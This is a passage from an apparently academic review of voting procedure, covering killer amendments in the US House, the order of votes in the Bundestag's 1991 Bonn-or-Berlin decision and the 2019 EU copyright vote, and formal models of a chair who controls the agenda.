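In the last stage, Finocchiaro and Jenkins read the congressional debates and press reports on the seven bills. Following Jenkins and Munger, they looked for an amendment that split the majority party, concerned a subject constituents cared about and was simple enough to understand at once. A strategic vote is hardest to defend to constituents under these conditions.

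They found three of the seven unconvincing. A budget resolution for 1980 had failed because of a late-night vote, absent members and poor party discipline. A budget enforcement bill of 2004 lacked the votes to pass with or without its amendment. The third was a 1974 bill to build a convention centre in Washington, D.C., named after Eisenhower, to which the House had added a non-binding local referendum. One member claimed in the debate that some supporters of the referendum had admitted they wanted to kill the project. But it was unclear whether many members' constituents cared, and the amendment's sponsor chaired the committee responsible for the city, so he was unlikely to be trying to kill the bill.

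That leaves four new cases besides Powell's. The last column of the table shows how many opponents of each amended bill would have had to vote yes, with the same turnout, for it to pass.

| Year | Bill | What the amendment did | Amendment | Final vote | Votes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | School construction | Denied money to states defying the ruling on segregation | 225–192 | 194–224 | 16 |
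| 1974 | Sugar programme | Added wage protections for sugar workers, in two amendments | 244–143 and 233–151 | 175–209 | 18 |
| 1977 | Budget targets for 1978 | Raised defence spending | 225–184 | 84–320 | 119 |
| 1982 | Budget for 1983 | Moved money from defence to Medicare | 228–196 | 159–265 | 54 |
| 1983 | Treasury and postal funding | Barred health-benefit funds from paying for most abortions | 226–182 | 141–259 | 60 |

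If an amendment killed a bill, enough members to reverse the bill's defeat must have opposed the amended version but been willing to vote for the original. The number required is higher if the amendment also won the bill some new supporters.

Of the four new cases, the sugar bill needed the fewest extra votes. The chair of the Agriculture Committee warned the House not to turn a sugar programme into a "social welfare program", and other members predicted that the amendments would sink the bill. Southern Democrats and conservative Republicans opposed the amendments. In the final vote, many of these Republicans joined northern liberals in defeating the bill. Reports at the time suggested that the labour provisions might have been the "crucial blow". But the liberals who voted against the bill with the labour provisions would hardly have preferred it without them, so the claim holds only if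 at least 18 Republicans would have accepted the original.

The abortion amendment has the clearest pattern on the map, with the lines for the two votes crossing at almost a right angle. Republicans opposed the funding bill both before and after the House added the abortion restriction, and the restriction lost the bill the support of a number of liberal Democrats. One member said that the bill would have passed if the "pro-choice people" had voted for it, but this is one participant's opinion, and it could be right only if there were at least 60 such people.

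The 1977 budget resolution is a weaker case. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that the increase in defence spending drove away liberal Democrats, but the House also adopted other amendments that raised the deficit and made Republican support even less likely. Only 84 members voted in favour at the end, so it is hard to attribute the defeat to a single amendment, and nobody has shown that 119 opponents would have voted for the original.

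The 1982 case does not fit the definition, because Representative Mary Rose Oakar's amendment was never part of the budget resolution that the House defeated by 265 to 159. The House was considering several complete replacements for the resolution, under a rule that the one with the most votes would win. Oakar's amendment changed the Republican replacement, which many observers had expected to win. That replacement failed, possibly because of the amendment.

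A further problem with this case is that the statistical and historical evidence concern different votes. Oakar moved two amendments, one to the Republican replacement and one to a Democratic one. The statistical tests rated the amendment to the Democratic replacement "possible" and the amendment to the Republican one "unlikely", but the historical argument is about the Republican one. The difference in the ratings is small, because the map predicted the vote on that amendment only slightly better than it predicted the final vote.

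Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that the sponsors of the 1977 and 1983 amendments may have wanted to change policy more than to defeat the bill. These can still count as killer amendments, since an amendment can kill a bill by accident. But the same reasoning weakens one of their arguments against counting the Washington referendum as a killer amendment, that its sponsor was unlikely to be plotting against the project.

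For all four new cases, the evidence that the original had a majority comes from contemporary reports and participants' remarks, and none of it is as strong as the whip count for the school bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins are therefore right to say "at most five". If even one or two of the new cases are real, however, race is not the only issue that can make a killer amendment work. Labour rights, defence, Medicare and abortion each divided a party and were easy for voters to understand.

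### Why so few?

At most five bills in more than fifty years is a small number, but the several possible reasons for it have different implications for the power of amendments.

Members may defeat killer amendments by voting strategically. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's data would miss these cases because they searched only for amendments that passed. Wilkerson's results are evidence against this being the main reason so few killer amendments were found, at least for the 1990s, since he rarely found strategic voting even on amendments that members had called killers. A few members may still have voted strategically each time without the map being able to identify them.

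Opponents may also find it hard to create a majority cycle. McKelvey's theorem guarantees that some path away from a bill exists when there are several issues, but an opponent needs one particular amendment that can pass and then cause the amended bill to fail. Members may seldom find such an amendment for an actual bill.

The timing of the cases suggests a third explanation, control of the agenda. All four new cases fall between 1974 and 1983. Reforms in the early 1970s had made it easier for members to demand a recorded vote on an amendment, and the number of such votes rose sharply, peaking in 1977 and 1978. From the 1980s, majority party leaders increasingly used special rules, which set the terms of debate for a single bill and can limit or forbid amendments. Eight of the 26 candidate bills date from 1985 or later, but Finocchiaro and Jenkins accept none of them. They describe successful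 killer amendments as failures of agenda control, which typically happen when a dissenting member of the majority party gets the chance to propose one. In 1983 the House fought over the special rule before it took up the abortion amendment.

The early years of this period are harder to interpret because most votes on amendments went unrecorded before the reforms, and the search includes an amendment only if there was a roll call on it. The Powell bill is the only one of the 26 from between 1953 and 1970. An amendment adopted without a roll call could have killed a bill in those years without appearing in the data. But strategic votes carry less risk when they are unrecorded, so there may really have been fewer killer amendments.

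The search also cannot detect threats that worked. If leaders know that an opponent has a dangerous amendment ready, they may keep the bill off the floor or offer the opponent something in exchange for dropping it. In either case the amendment has changed the outcome without a vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins raise this problem. Their count measures how often killer amendments succeed in public, which could be rare because the threat is weak or because leaders take it seriously. Roll calls cannot distinguish between these explanations, but private records might. *Toward a theory of minority-party influence in the U.S. Congress* (Jenkins, Monroe and Provins, 2023) uses whip counts alongside amendment votes to study the leverage of a party that does not control the agenda.

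The Senate is another gap, and perhaps the best place to look next. *Interbranch Warfare*, an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, points out that Senate leaders have no equivalent of the House's special rules, and scholars have reported sharp increases in the number of amendments that senators propose on the floor. The trend in the House has gone the other way. *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules in the United States House of Representatives* (McKissick 2024) describes how ordinary members vote for rules that take away their own power to amend. Such rules protect a bill from killer amendments, but they do so by letting the leaders who write them decide which changes the House may consider.

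## Two parliamentary votes with a disputed order: Bonn or Berlin, and EU copyright

European parliaments rely less than the US House on special rules for single bills and more on standing rules and agreements between parties. These look less open to abuse because nobody designs them for one bill. In 1991 the German Bundestag chose its future seat under a voting order the parties had negotiated, and in 2019 the European Parliament voted on whether to change the voting order for a copyright law. In both cases, a different order could have produced a different result.

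### Five motions on the seat of government

West Germany's parliament and government had sat in Bonn since 1949. The treaty that united the country in 1990 made Berlin the capital but left the seat of parliament and government to be decided later, as Geißler, Laufs and colleagues (1991) noted at the start of their motion, *Konsensantrag Berlin/Bonn*. On 20 June 1991, after about twelve hours of debate, the Bundestag had five motions before it. The parliament's research service summarises what each proposed (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2016).

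| Motion | Leading sponsors | Parliament | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Heiner Geißler (Christian Democrat) | Berlin | Bonn |
| One city | Otto Schily, Peter Conradi (Social Democrats) | Same city as the government | Same city as parliament |
| Bonn | Norbert Blüm (Christian Democrat), Horst Ehmke (Social Democrat) | Bonn | Bonn, with second offices in Berlin |
| Berlin | Willy Brandt (Social Democrat), Wolfgang Schäuble (Christian Democrat) | Berlin | Berlin, with mainly administrative parts in Bonn |
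| Berlin at once | Gregor Gysi (PDS, a small left-wing party) | Berlin | Berlin, with immediate effect |

Each of the two main motions offered the losing city something. The motion for Bonn (Blüm, Bötsch and Ehmke, 1991) promised Berlin a treaty to cover the special costs of being the capital. The motion for Berlin (Brandt and Hirsch, 1991) recommended that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, stay in Bonn.

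The parties settled the order in advance. According to Bode, in *Die Hauptstadtfrage*, the leaders of the parliamentary groups and representatives of the other constitutional bodies had agreed on a voting procedure in April, two months before the sponsors dated their motions. The Council of Elders, in which the Bundestag's president and the groups arrange its business, then agreed on an order for the five. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), the official record of the sitting, sets it out:

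1. A vote on the compromise, which would pass if it got more yes votes than no votes
2. A vote on the one-city motion, under the same rule
3. A single ballot card listing the other three, with a run-off between the top two if none had a majority

The third step adapted a procedure in the Bundestag's rules. When President Rita Süssmuth told members that the changes departed from those rules and asked whether they agreed, nobody objected.

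After the first two motions failed, Gysi withdrew his. He said that a first round on three motions would show how much support each had and encourage tactical voting in the second round. The last ballot therefore became a choice between Bonn and Berlin.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 147 | 489 | 18 |
| One city | 288 | 340 | 29 |

| Last ballot | Votes |
|---|---|
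| Berlin | 338 |
| Bonn | 320 |
| Abstentions | 1 |
| Invalid | 1 |

These are the final counts, which differ by a vote or so from those Süssmuth announced in the chamber. The difference changed no result. Berlin won by 18 votes, so ten members could have reversed the decision by changing sides.

### What the roll calls reveal about members' rankings

A majority preferred Berlin to Bonn, but whether another order would have changed the outcome also depends on how members ranked the compromise. All three votes were by name, so matching the names shows how supporters of the first two motions voted in the third.

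| Last ballot | Members | Had voted for the compromise | Had voted for one city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 338 | 116 | 145 |
| Bonn | 320 | 30 | 142 |

One supporter of each motion appears under neither city. The compromise drew most of its support from Berlin's side, although it would have left the government in Bonn. Supporters of the one-city motion split almost evenly between the two cities, as one would expect, since the motion left the choice of city open.

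If everyone who voted for the compromise liked it best, and everyone else liked the option they chose in the final vote best, then 290 members put Bonn first, 222 put Berlin first and 147 put the compromise first. Bonn would then have had the most first choices, but not a majority.

The votes are an imperfect guide to first choices, though. Four of the eleven sponsors whom the order paper names for the Berlin motion also voted for the compromise. They may have wanted to secure at least the parliament for Berlin in case Bonn won the last ballot. Ina Albowitz, a Free Democrat from the Bonn region, handed in a speech for the record in which she supported Bonn and called every plan to divide the two institutions unacceptable, but the roll call lists her as voting for the compromise. She may have made a mistake, or she may have wanted to keep Bonn from losing everything to Berlin.

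Second choices are even harder to determine. On one view, the compromise lies halfway between the other two options, so supporters of each city would prefer it to the other city. Blüm's speech gives some support to this view for the Bonn side. He warned that a move would affect the jobs of a hundred thousand people in the region, and the compromise would have spared many of them by keeping the ministries there.

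On another view, separating parliament from government was the worst option. The Social Democrat Freimut Duve said he found many arguments for both cities convincing and was voting for Berlin, but that Geißler's plan to separate everything did not convince him at all. He evidently ranked Berlin first, Bonn second and the compromise last. Many others seem to have agreed with him, since the one-city motion received 288 votes.

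### Which other orders would have changed the result

The table applies both views to the figures above, assuming members vote sincerely. In the middle column, everyone who does not rank the compromise first ranks it second. In the last column, the rankings are the same except that members who supported the one-city motion but not the compromise rank the compromise last.

| Procedure | Compromise is the general second choice | One-city supporters rank it last |
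|---|---|---|
| Compromise first, then Bonn against Berlin (the actual order) | Berlin, 338–320 | Berlin, 338–320 |
| Bonn first, then compromise against Berlin | Compromise, 437–222 | Berlin, 363–296 |
| Berlin first, then compromise against Bonn | Compromise, 369–290 | Bonn, 429–230 |
| One ballot, most votes wins | Bonn, with 290 | Bonn, with 290 |
| One ballot, then a run-off between the top two | Berlin, 338–320 | Berlin, 338–320 |

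In the middle column, the compromise is the Condorcet winner. The Bundestag rejected it by more than three to one because it was voted on first, when members who would have accepted it still hoped to get their favourite city. In the last column, Berlin is the Condorcet winner, and the order helped by putting it to the vote last.

The last column fits the evidence better, because the middle one leaves out how 288 members had just voted. But it still rests on an assumption about how 141 Bonn supporters who had backed the one-city motion would have voted. If 34 of them had preferred the compromise to losing the ministries as well, the compromise would have beaten Berlin by one vote. That number is not implausible, since a member can oppose separation in principle and still prefer it to losing both institutions. Berlin was probably the Condorcet winner, but the roll calls are not enough to prove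 it.

Sincere voting is also a strong assumption for the third of Berlin's supporters, 116 members, who had backed the compromise. If Berlin had come first, they might have seen that Bonn could win the next vote and voted for Berlin at once. With everyone voting, Berlin would have needed at least 108 of them to pass. Some had apparently voted for the compromise as a safeguard, so they could look ahead, but Berlin would have failed if more than eight of the 116 had not voted for it.

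Gysi's withdrawal probably mattered less than he feared. The roll call lists 15 members of his group as voting for Berlin. If all 15 had voted only for their own motion and not taken part in the run-off, Berlin would still have led by 323 to 320. His objection is odd in one respect, since a first round would have served as a straw vote, which usually works against the agenda setter. In a run-off between two options, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. But both camps could have learned from the first round exactly how many members they still had to win over.

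Süssmuth, who was in the chair, did not manipulate the order. She voted for Bonn and had to announce its defeat. The parties were also split. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Christian Democrats voted 146 to 124 for Berlin and the Social Democrats 126 to 110 for Bonn, so the group leaders on the Council of Elders could hardly have agreed on an order that served a party interest. But they put the compromise where an option that is many members' second choice does worst, which shows that a procedure everyone accepts beforehand can still favour one of the options.

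### The EU copyright vote of 26 March 2019

The European Parliament's dispute was about whether a majority could vote on parts of a text before voting on the whole. Its negotiators had reached a provisional agreement with the Council, which represents the member states, on a copyright directive. Two provisions were especially controversial. Article 11 gave newspaper publishers a new right over online uses of their work, and Article 13 made online platforms responsible for what users upload, which critics expected to lead to automatic filters.

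Members had tabled amendments to delete these articles, but Parliament was due to vote first on the agreed text as a whole. If it passed, the amendments would lapse. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, therefore proposed voting on all the amendments before the agreed text. Agence Europe's *Clarification on holding of vote in European Parliament that approved copyright reform* (2019) reports that members rejected her proposal by five votes and then adopted the directive.

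| Question | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the amendments first? | 312 | 317 | not reported |
| Adopt the agreed text? | 348 | 274 | 36 |

The count on the first question comes from *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote*, published by CREATe, a British copyright research centre. COMMUNIA, an association that had campaigned against the directive, gives the same figures and says the motion would have let Parliament remove Article 13 and keep the rest.

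The vote on the order decided whether members would have a third option besides the agreed text and no directive. Without that option, a member who wanted the reform without Article 13 had to accept both or reject both. Only 274 members voted against the agreed text, so at least 38 of the 312 who had wanted to vote on amendments did not vote against it. They may have abstained, stayed away or voted for it, and some of them presumably wanted a shorter directive.

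It is unknown whether the shorter form had a majority. Regner's proposal was to consider deletions, so some members may have voted for it while intending to keep both articles. Others may have favoured the deletions but opposed the proposal because an amended text would have needed the Council's consent again, two months before the European elections. For them, a successful amendment might have been a killer amendment. Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves copyright reform* reports that the two largest groups, the centre-right EPP and Regner's own Social Democrats, voted mostly for the agreement, while the liberal group split.

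### Thirteen members and the wrong question

After the vote, 13 members said they had pressed the wrong button. Ten had meant to support voting on amendments, two had meant to oppose it and one had meant to abstain, according to The Week's *Thirteen European Parliament members accidentally voted the wrong way*, which relays a report in The Verge. Gizmodo names two of the 13, Peter Lundgren and Kristina Winberg.

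CREATe and Gizmodo attribute this to a last-minute change in the voting order. The surviving accounts differ on some details of what moved, but Agence Europe calls Regner's proposal an oral amendment, which would mean that members heard it in the chamber and did not have it in writing. Many members vote from prepared lists. The campaign group epicenter.works had published one, the *Voting List for the Copyright Directive*, which recommended deleting both articles. A member who opposed the agreed text and expected to vote on it next would press "no". If the vote was in fact on Regner's proposal, that "no" helped to keep the amendments from coming to a vote.

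Her proposal would have passed by 315 to 314 if three members had switched from "no" to "yes". The corrected result would be about 320 to 309 using The Week's breakdown, or 319 to 314 according to CREATe, so the proposal passes in both versions. CREATe's figure fits only if some of the ten had abstained or not voted, rather than voting against.

Members' corrections to their votes did not change the law. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2019) list "Corrections to votes and voting intentions" as a separate item after the day's votes. SaveYourInternet, a campaign site that published how each member voted, explains that members have up to two weeks to state in the official record how they meant to vote, but that this does not change the result.

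This rule is sensible, because if corrections counted, every member could wait for the result and then vote again. But it also makes corrections weaker evidence of what members intended. A member under pressure from a campaign that publishes names can repair their record without changing the result. The claimed mistakes also ran heavily in one direction. If the twelve members who said they had voted for the wrong side had been equally likely to err either way, ten or more of them would have been supporters of the amendments only about one time in fifty. The change in the order may have confused opponents of the directive more than its supporters, or opponents may have had more reason to announce a mistake. Even so, the margin was so small that seven of the ten corrections could be false and the other three would still have been enough to change the result, if all three members had voted against.

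Newspapers claimed more than the evidence supports. Griffin (2019), in *MEPs approved controversial ‘meme ban’ EU copyright law by accident*, rightly reported that correcting the mistaken votes would have changed a result, but it was the result of the vote on the order. Parliament approved the directive by a margin of 74 votes, and nobody knows how it would have voted on Article 13 alone.

### Taking the most far-reaching proposal first

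Parliaments try to prevent anyone from choosing the voting order by fixing it in their rules. A common rule in continental Europe, and in many councils and associations, is to vote on the most far-reaching proposal first and work towards the mildest. In the European Parliament's version, the rival amendment that departs furthest from the original text comes first, and the president decides if there is doubt about which one that is.

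On a single scale, the rule works well. Take the five club members from the first section, whose favourite membership fees are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90, and suppose that each favourite is also a proposal. The club has no fee now, so 90 is the most far-reaching. Under the successive procedure, with members voting yes only for the best option still available, the votes go like this:

1. 90 gets one vote and fails.
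2. 60 gets two votes, from the members at 60 and 90, and fails.
3. 50 gets three votes, from the members at 50, 60 and 90, and passes.

The club adopts the median voter's favourite, which is the Condorcet winner. Starting with 20 and working upwards would give the same result. When the voting reaches the median from either end, everyone whose favourite has already lost prefers the median to the remaining options, and together with the median voter they form a majority. Whoever sets this order doesn't need to know the members' preferences and can't gain by setting it.

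If the chair mistakenly takes 50 before 60, the members at 60 and 90 vote against 50 because they are waiting for 60, and only one member votes for it. When 60 comes up, the member at 50 prefers it to 30, so it passes. The mistake changes the result from 50 to 60.

No chair would make that mistake with fees, which can be ranked by amount, but motions about texts have no such numbers. In 1991, which motion went furthest depended on the starting point. Compared with where the institutions actually were, the most far-reaching proposal was to move everything to Berlin, and Gysi's version, with immediate effect, went further than Brandt's. Compared with the treaty, which had already made Berlin the capital, the most far-reaching proposal was to keep parliament and government in Bonn. A presiding officer who took the first view would have put the Berlin motions to the vote first, and by the last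 column of the table, sincere voters would then have chosen Bonn. One who took the second view would have put the Bonn motion first, and they would have chosen Berlin.

Copyright raises a similar difficulty. Deleting Article 11 and deleting Article 13 would change different parts of the law, so there is no scale for ranking which goes further. Yet the order can change the result if members' views of one article depend on whether the other is deleted, as with the library board's two additions.

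The rule also gives some influence to whoever words the proposals. A sponsor can make a motion more far-reaching by adding a deadline or an extra duty, or milder by dropping one, and so move it up or down the list. Fixed rules therefore limit discretion most where options differ in one measurable respect. In other cases, they shift discretion to the president, the officials who prepare the voting list and, to a lesser extent, the sponsors. This is still better than letting the chair set the order without any rule, since anyone can challenge a ruling by citing the rule.

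Parliaments can let members decide the voting order instead of the president, as Regner's proposal did. The order then has majority support, but for members who can see where each order leads, the vote is also a first vote on the substance. Members who cannot see this, or who misunderstand the question, may give their opponents a victory that a later correction cannot undo. In 1991 Süssmuth explained the whole sequence at ten in the morning, almost eleven hours before the first vote, and the vice-president in the chair named the motion and repeated the rule for passing it before he opened the voting.

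## A chair who can make a new proposal after every vote

When members know the agenda in advance, as they did in the Bundestag, and vote strategically, an agenda setter can get only some of the options chosen. This protection largely disappears if the setter can wait for each result before making the next proposal, instead of having to fix the list before voting begins.

### What strategic voters allow on a fixed list

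The four-option example from the first section shows the limits. Voter 1 ranks the options X, Y, Z, W, voter 2 ranks them Y, Z, W, X, and voter 3 ranks them Z, W, X, Y, so X, Y and Z form a majority cycle and W beats only X.

One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Z covers W, because Z beats both W and X, the only option that W beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers, which here are X, Y and Z. Miller, who introduced the idea in 1980, proved that strategic voters using the amendment procedure always end up with an uncovered option. An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or through one intermediate. X loses to Z, for example, but it beats Y, which beats Z.

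The uncovered set can still include options that no order of votes would produce. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, identified exactly which options an order can produce, now called the Banks set. The winner for a given order is found by working backward from the option that enters last. That option starts in contention, and each earlier option is added only if it beats every option already in contention. The last one added wins. If the order is Z, Y, X, W, then W starts in contention, X loses to W and stays out, Y beats W and is added, and Z loses to Y and stays out, so the group adopts Y.

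To win, an option therefore needs a set of supporting options that it beats and that do not form a cycle among themselves, such that no rival beats the option and all its supporters. Banks gives an example with nine options in which one is uncovered but can never win. It would need three particular supporters to block every rival, but those three form a cycle, so only two of them can be in contention at once. Whichever two they are, some rival beats both of them and the option itself.

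The setter keeps some choice, since Banks also proves that the set has at least three members whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, assume no particular rules for making proposals. They find that the lists a group could settle on also lead to the Banks set under the amendment procedure.

The position of the status quo narrows the choice further. Suppose the status quo is Z, and the chair ranks the options W, X, Y, Z. If Z enters last, the chair can get only Y, the one option that beats it. If Z enters first, the chair can get X by proposing X and then Y, because members foresee that rejecting X would lead to Y, and a majority prefers X to Y. But no fixed list of this kind produces W. Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) studies how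 agenda rules constrain strategic voters. The version published in 1984 shows that when the status quo enters first, the chair can get only options that the status quo does not cover.

With several issues, this limit is often tight. According to Feld and colleagues, McKelvey proved in 1986 that the size of the uncovered set depends on the size of the yolk. When members' favourites lie close together, a setter with a fixed list can barely move the decision from where it started, but if members vote sincerely, the decision can end up anywhere.

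### Other kinds of list

Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that these results apply only to the amendment procedure. Real agendas, especially in Congress, often have a different structure. When Ordeshook and Schwartz allowed every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, the setter's influence grew even with strategic voting, although they also proved some limits on that influence.

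The successive procedure shows how much the type of agenda can matter. Suppose the chair puts W, X and Y to a yes-or-no vote in that order, and Z stands if all three fail. Y would beat Z, so the vote on X is in effect between X and Y, and X would pass. The first vote is therefore between W and X. Voters 2 and 3 prefer W to X, so the group adopts W on the first vote, although all three members prefer Z.

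The economist Sean Horan lists several surveys and case studies that support Ordeshook and Schwartz. In *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021), he describes what happens in Congress when members propose two incompatible amendments to a bill. They vote on the first, and can vote on the second only if the first fails. They then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo. Members never vote directly between the two amendments, so a member who prefers the second has to vote against the first and hope that the second passes.

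Horan also shows that no agenda with more than two options treats them all equally. An option in last place under the amendment procedure, or in either of the last two places under the successive procedure, can win only if it is a Condorcet winner. Since the status quo normally comes last, strategic voters keep it only if it beats every alternative.

### Proposing in real time

In all these models the chair writes the list before the first vote. Many chairs instead see how each vote goes before deciding what to propose next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a group with an odd number of voters and a chair who has no vote but makes every proposal. In each round the chair proposes one option, and the members choose between it and the status quo. The winner becomes the new status quo. The number of rounds is finite and known in advance,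 and the status quo after the last round takes effect. Everyone knows everyone's preferences and looks ahead.

Nobody can make a binding promise about later rounds, which could have weakened the chair. A chair with a fixed list can threaten members with a bad proposal later on, but a chair who makes proposals in real time will make that one only if it is in the chair's own interest then.

Suppose the four-option example has three rounds. In the last round, the chair proposes its favorite among the options that beat the status quo. If the status quo is Z, it becomes Y; Y becomes X, and X becomes W. Members know this in the earlier rounds, so they compare the final results that each option would lead to.

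| Round | Status quo | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | Y | W | X | Voters 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Y | X | W | X | Voters 2 and 3 |
| 3 | X | W | W | X | Voters 2 and 3 |

The group moves from Z to W, although all three members prefer Z to W. In the first round, voter 3 votes to replace Z, voter 3's favourite, with Y, voter 3's last choice. Holding out for Z would not work, because voters 1 and 2 would replace it with Y in the last round. Voter 3 therefore settles for W.

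The chair could also propose W in the first round. If it passed, no later proposal could both win and suit the chair better, and if it failed, the group would end with X. So the group would vote two to one to replace Z with W, even though every member prefers Z.

The example works because from any option except W, the chair can find another that both the chair and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a decision "manipulable" if this is true of every option except the chair's favourite. They prove that the chair then gets that favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo, if there are finitely many options, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options. An equilibrium here is a set of plans in which nobody could do better by acting differently at any point, given what the others will do. If the decision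 is not manipulable, the chair never gets the favourite from at least one starting point, however many rounds there are.

### Dividing £100 among three members

For example, suppose members A, B and C start with £50, £30 and £20 of a £100 fund, the chair starts with nothing, and everyone cares only about their own share.

If only one vote remains, the chair proposes to take the largest of the members' shares and leave the other two unchanged. The members who keep their shares lose nothing, so they vote yes. This last vote is enough to predict every earlier one. The table lists the shares in the order A, B, C, chair.

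| Round | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 30, 20, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | A and B |
| 2 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | A and B |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | A and B |

In the first round, A votes to give up £50. If the proposal failed, the chair would still have two rounds, enough to take A's share and then B's. Looking ahead does not help A and B, because they can see that they will end with nothing whether the proposal passes or fails. They therefore have no reason to protect C, the only member with something left to lose.

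It would help if A, B and C all rejected every proposal, but A cannot count on the other two. In the last round, the chair could propose giving B and C an extra pound each and taking the rest of A's money, and B and C would gain by accepting.

The argument depends on how A and B vote when they are indifferent between two final results. Ali and colleagues assume that a member always breaks a given tie the same way. They also construct an equilibrium that violates this assumption, in which members side with the chair on ties only in the last two rounds. C then keeps £20 however many rounds there are, and the chair gets £80. The chair cannot buy the missing votes with small gifts in early rounds, since everyone knows the chair will take them back later. So the claim that the chair takes everything needs the assumption, but in this example the chair still takes most of the money without it.

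Under majority rule, the chair can always manipulate the division of money by taking something from one member and spreading it among everyone else. Three rounds are enough for a group of any size, even if a proposal needs a two-thirds majority. The chair can also manipulate any decision that they can combine with payments. If the group is choosing public projects and can share out their costs and benefits freely, the chair gets all of them built at the members' expense, including those that cost more than they are worth.

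### Decisions on one, two or three issues

On a single issue, the median voter limits how far the chair can move the outcome. Suppose that in the club whose members favour fees of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90, each member prefers whichever of two whole-number fees is closer to their favourite. The fee is now 20 and the chair wants 90. The chair can get 79, because it is slightly closer than 20 to the median member's favourite of 50, but no later proposal can raise the fee further. If the fee were already 50, the chair could not raise it at all, however many votes were held.

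With two issues, the decision is not manipulable if the chair's favourite lies outside the area spanned by the members' favourites. With three or more, Ali and colleagues prove that the decision is almost always manipulable, provided that everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite. Even if the members all want nearly the same thing and the chair wants something far from it, the chair still gets the outcome they want, or one arbitrarily close to it, if there are enough rounds.

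A chair therefore gains from adding issues. Town councillors deciding on the library and parks budgets could resist some of a clerk's wishes, but not if the clerk added the swimming pool's budget to the same series of votes. This works even if the pool already has exactly the budget the clerk wants. In practice, the clerk must know each councillor's view on all three budgets and have enough rounds to use that knowledge.

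### How much depends on the assumptions

The chair in these examples knows every member's ranking. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) drops this assumption in a related model, in which the chair keeps making proposals until one passes and each voter has private information. The chair can learn from rejections, but voters may reject an offer just to get a better one. If the voters' information is equally precise and becomes nearly perfect, a patient chair does as well as one who knows everything, so the chair's uncertainty does not reliably protect voters. If one voter is much better informed than the rest, the chair's power depends on how much the voters' preferences differ. In this model, requiring more votes to pass a proposal can also help the chair.

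The chair does not need to know whether the members look ahead. Sincere voters would pass the same three proposals, Y, X and W, because each beats the one before. The chairs Eckel and Holt studied lacked this advantage, because their control of a fixed list depended on guessing how many members voted strategically.

A mixed group is harder to predict, and Ali and colleagues leave the question open. Suppose voter 3 always votes sincerely, and voters 1 and 2 know this and look ahead. Voter 3's favourite is Z, so voter 3 rejects every attempt to replace it. Voter 2 can then vote no until the last round, when the only proposal the chair can pass is Y, voter 2's favourite. The chair gets a third choice instead of a first, and voter 3 gets the result they like least because they kept rejecting replacements for Z.

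The assumption that only the chair makes proposals matters more. If any member could make one last proposal after the chair had finished, voter 3 would move Z against W, and all three would vote for it. Z is voter 3's favourite, so the advantage would pass from the chair to whoever proposed last. Bernheim, Antonio Rangel and Luis Rayo found the same pattern in 2006 in a model of spending on local projects with a changing proposer, where the last proposer was effectively a dictator. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies proposers chosen at random, which would at least stop anyone from counting on the last turn.

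Evidence from the US House suggests that amendment rights are of limited help. *Amendment Politics and Agenda Setting* reports that floor amendments move bills away from the majority party's position but do not make the party more likely to be outvoted on final passage. House leaders can restrict which amendments reach the floor, so this evidence applies to limited amendment rights. Ali and colleagues cite studies showing that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to members with procedural authority. These findings fit their model, but chairs can also block bills, which would give them influence even if they could never propose twice.

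### Rules that weaken the chair

Requiring the chair to publish the full list of proposals before the first vote restores the limits described above, as long as the group uses the amendment procedure. The chair can then reach only a proposal that beats the status quo in one step, or in two steps by beating another proposal that does. In the four-option example, the chair gets X instead of W. In the division of the £100, each step needs two of the three members, so at least one member has to accept both steps and will not end up with less than at the start. C is the cheapest to satisfy, at £20, so the chair gets at most £80.

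Switching to the successive procedure, or to one in which the chair can move to end the debate, does not help if the chair still makes proposals in real time. Ali and colleagues show that all these procedures then lead to the same result, although they lead to different results when the list of proposals is fixed in advance.

A larger majority mostly slows the chair down. In a group of 12, the chair can take all the money in four rounds if a proposal needs nine votes, and in 12 rounds if it needs 11. A veto gives its holder more protection. If no proposal could pass without A's vote, A would keep the £50, but B and C would still lose everything. Only a unanimity rule would protect all three, but it would also let any one of them block an improvement that the other two wanted.

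Removing the deadline also helps. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied chairs who can keep proposing without limit. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process ends when a proposal fails or the chair stops. In the four-option example, the chair can no longer promise to stop at X, because the chair could always go on from X to W. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer Y to W, so once the group has reached Y, they reject X. The chair ends with Y, the same result as with a single proposal.

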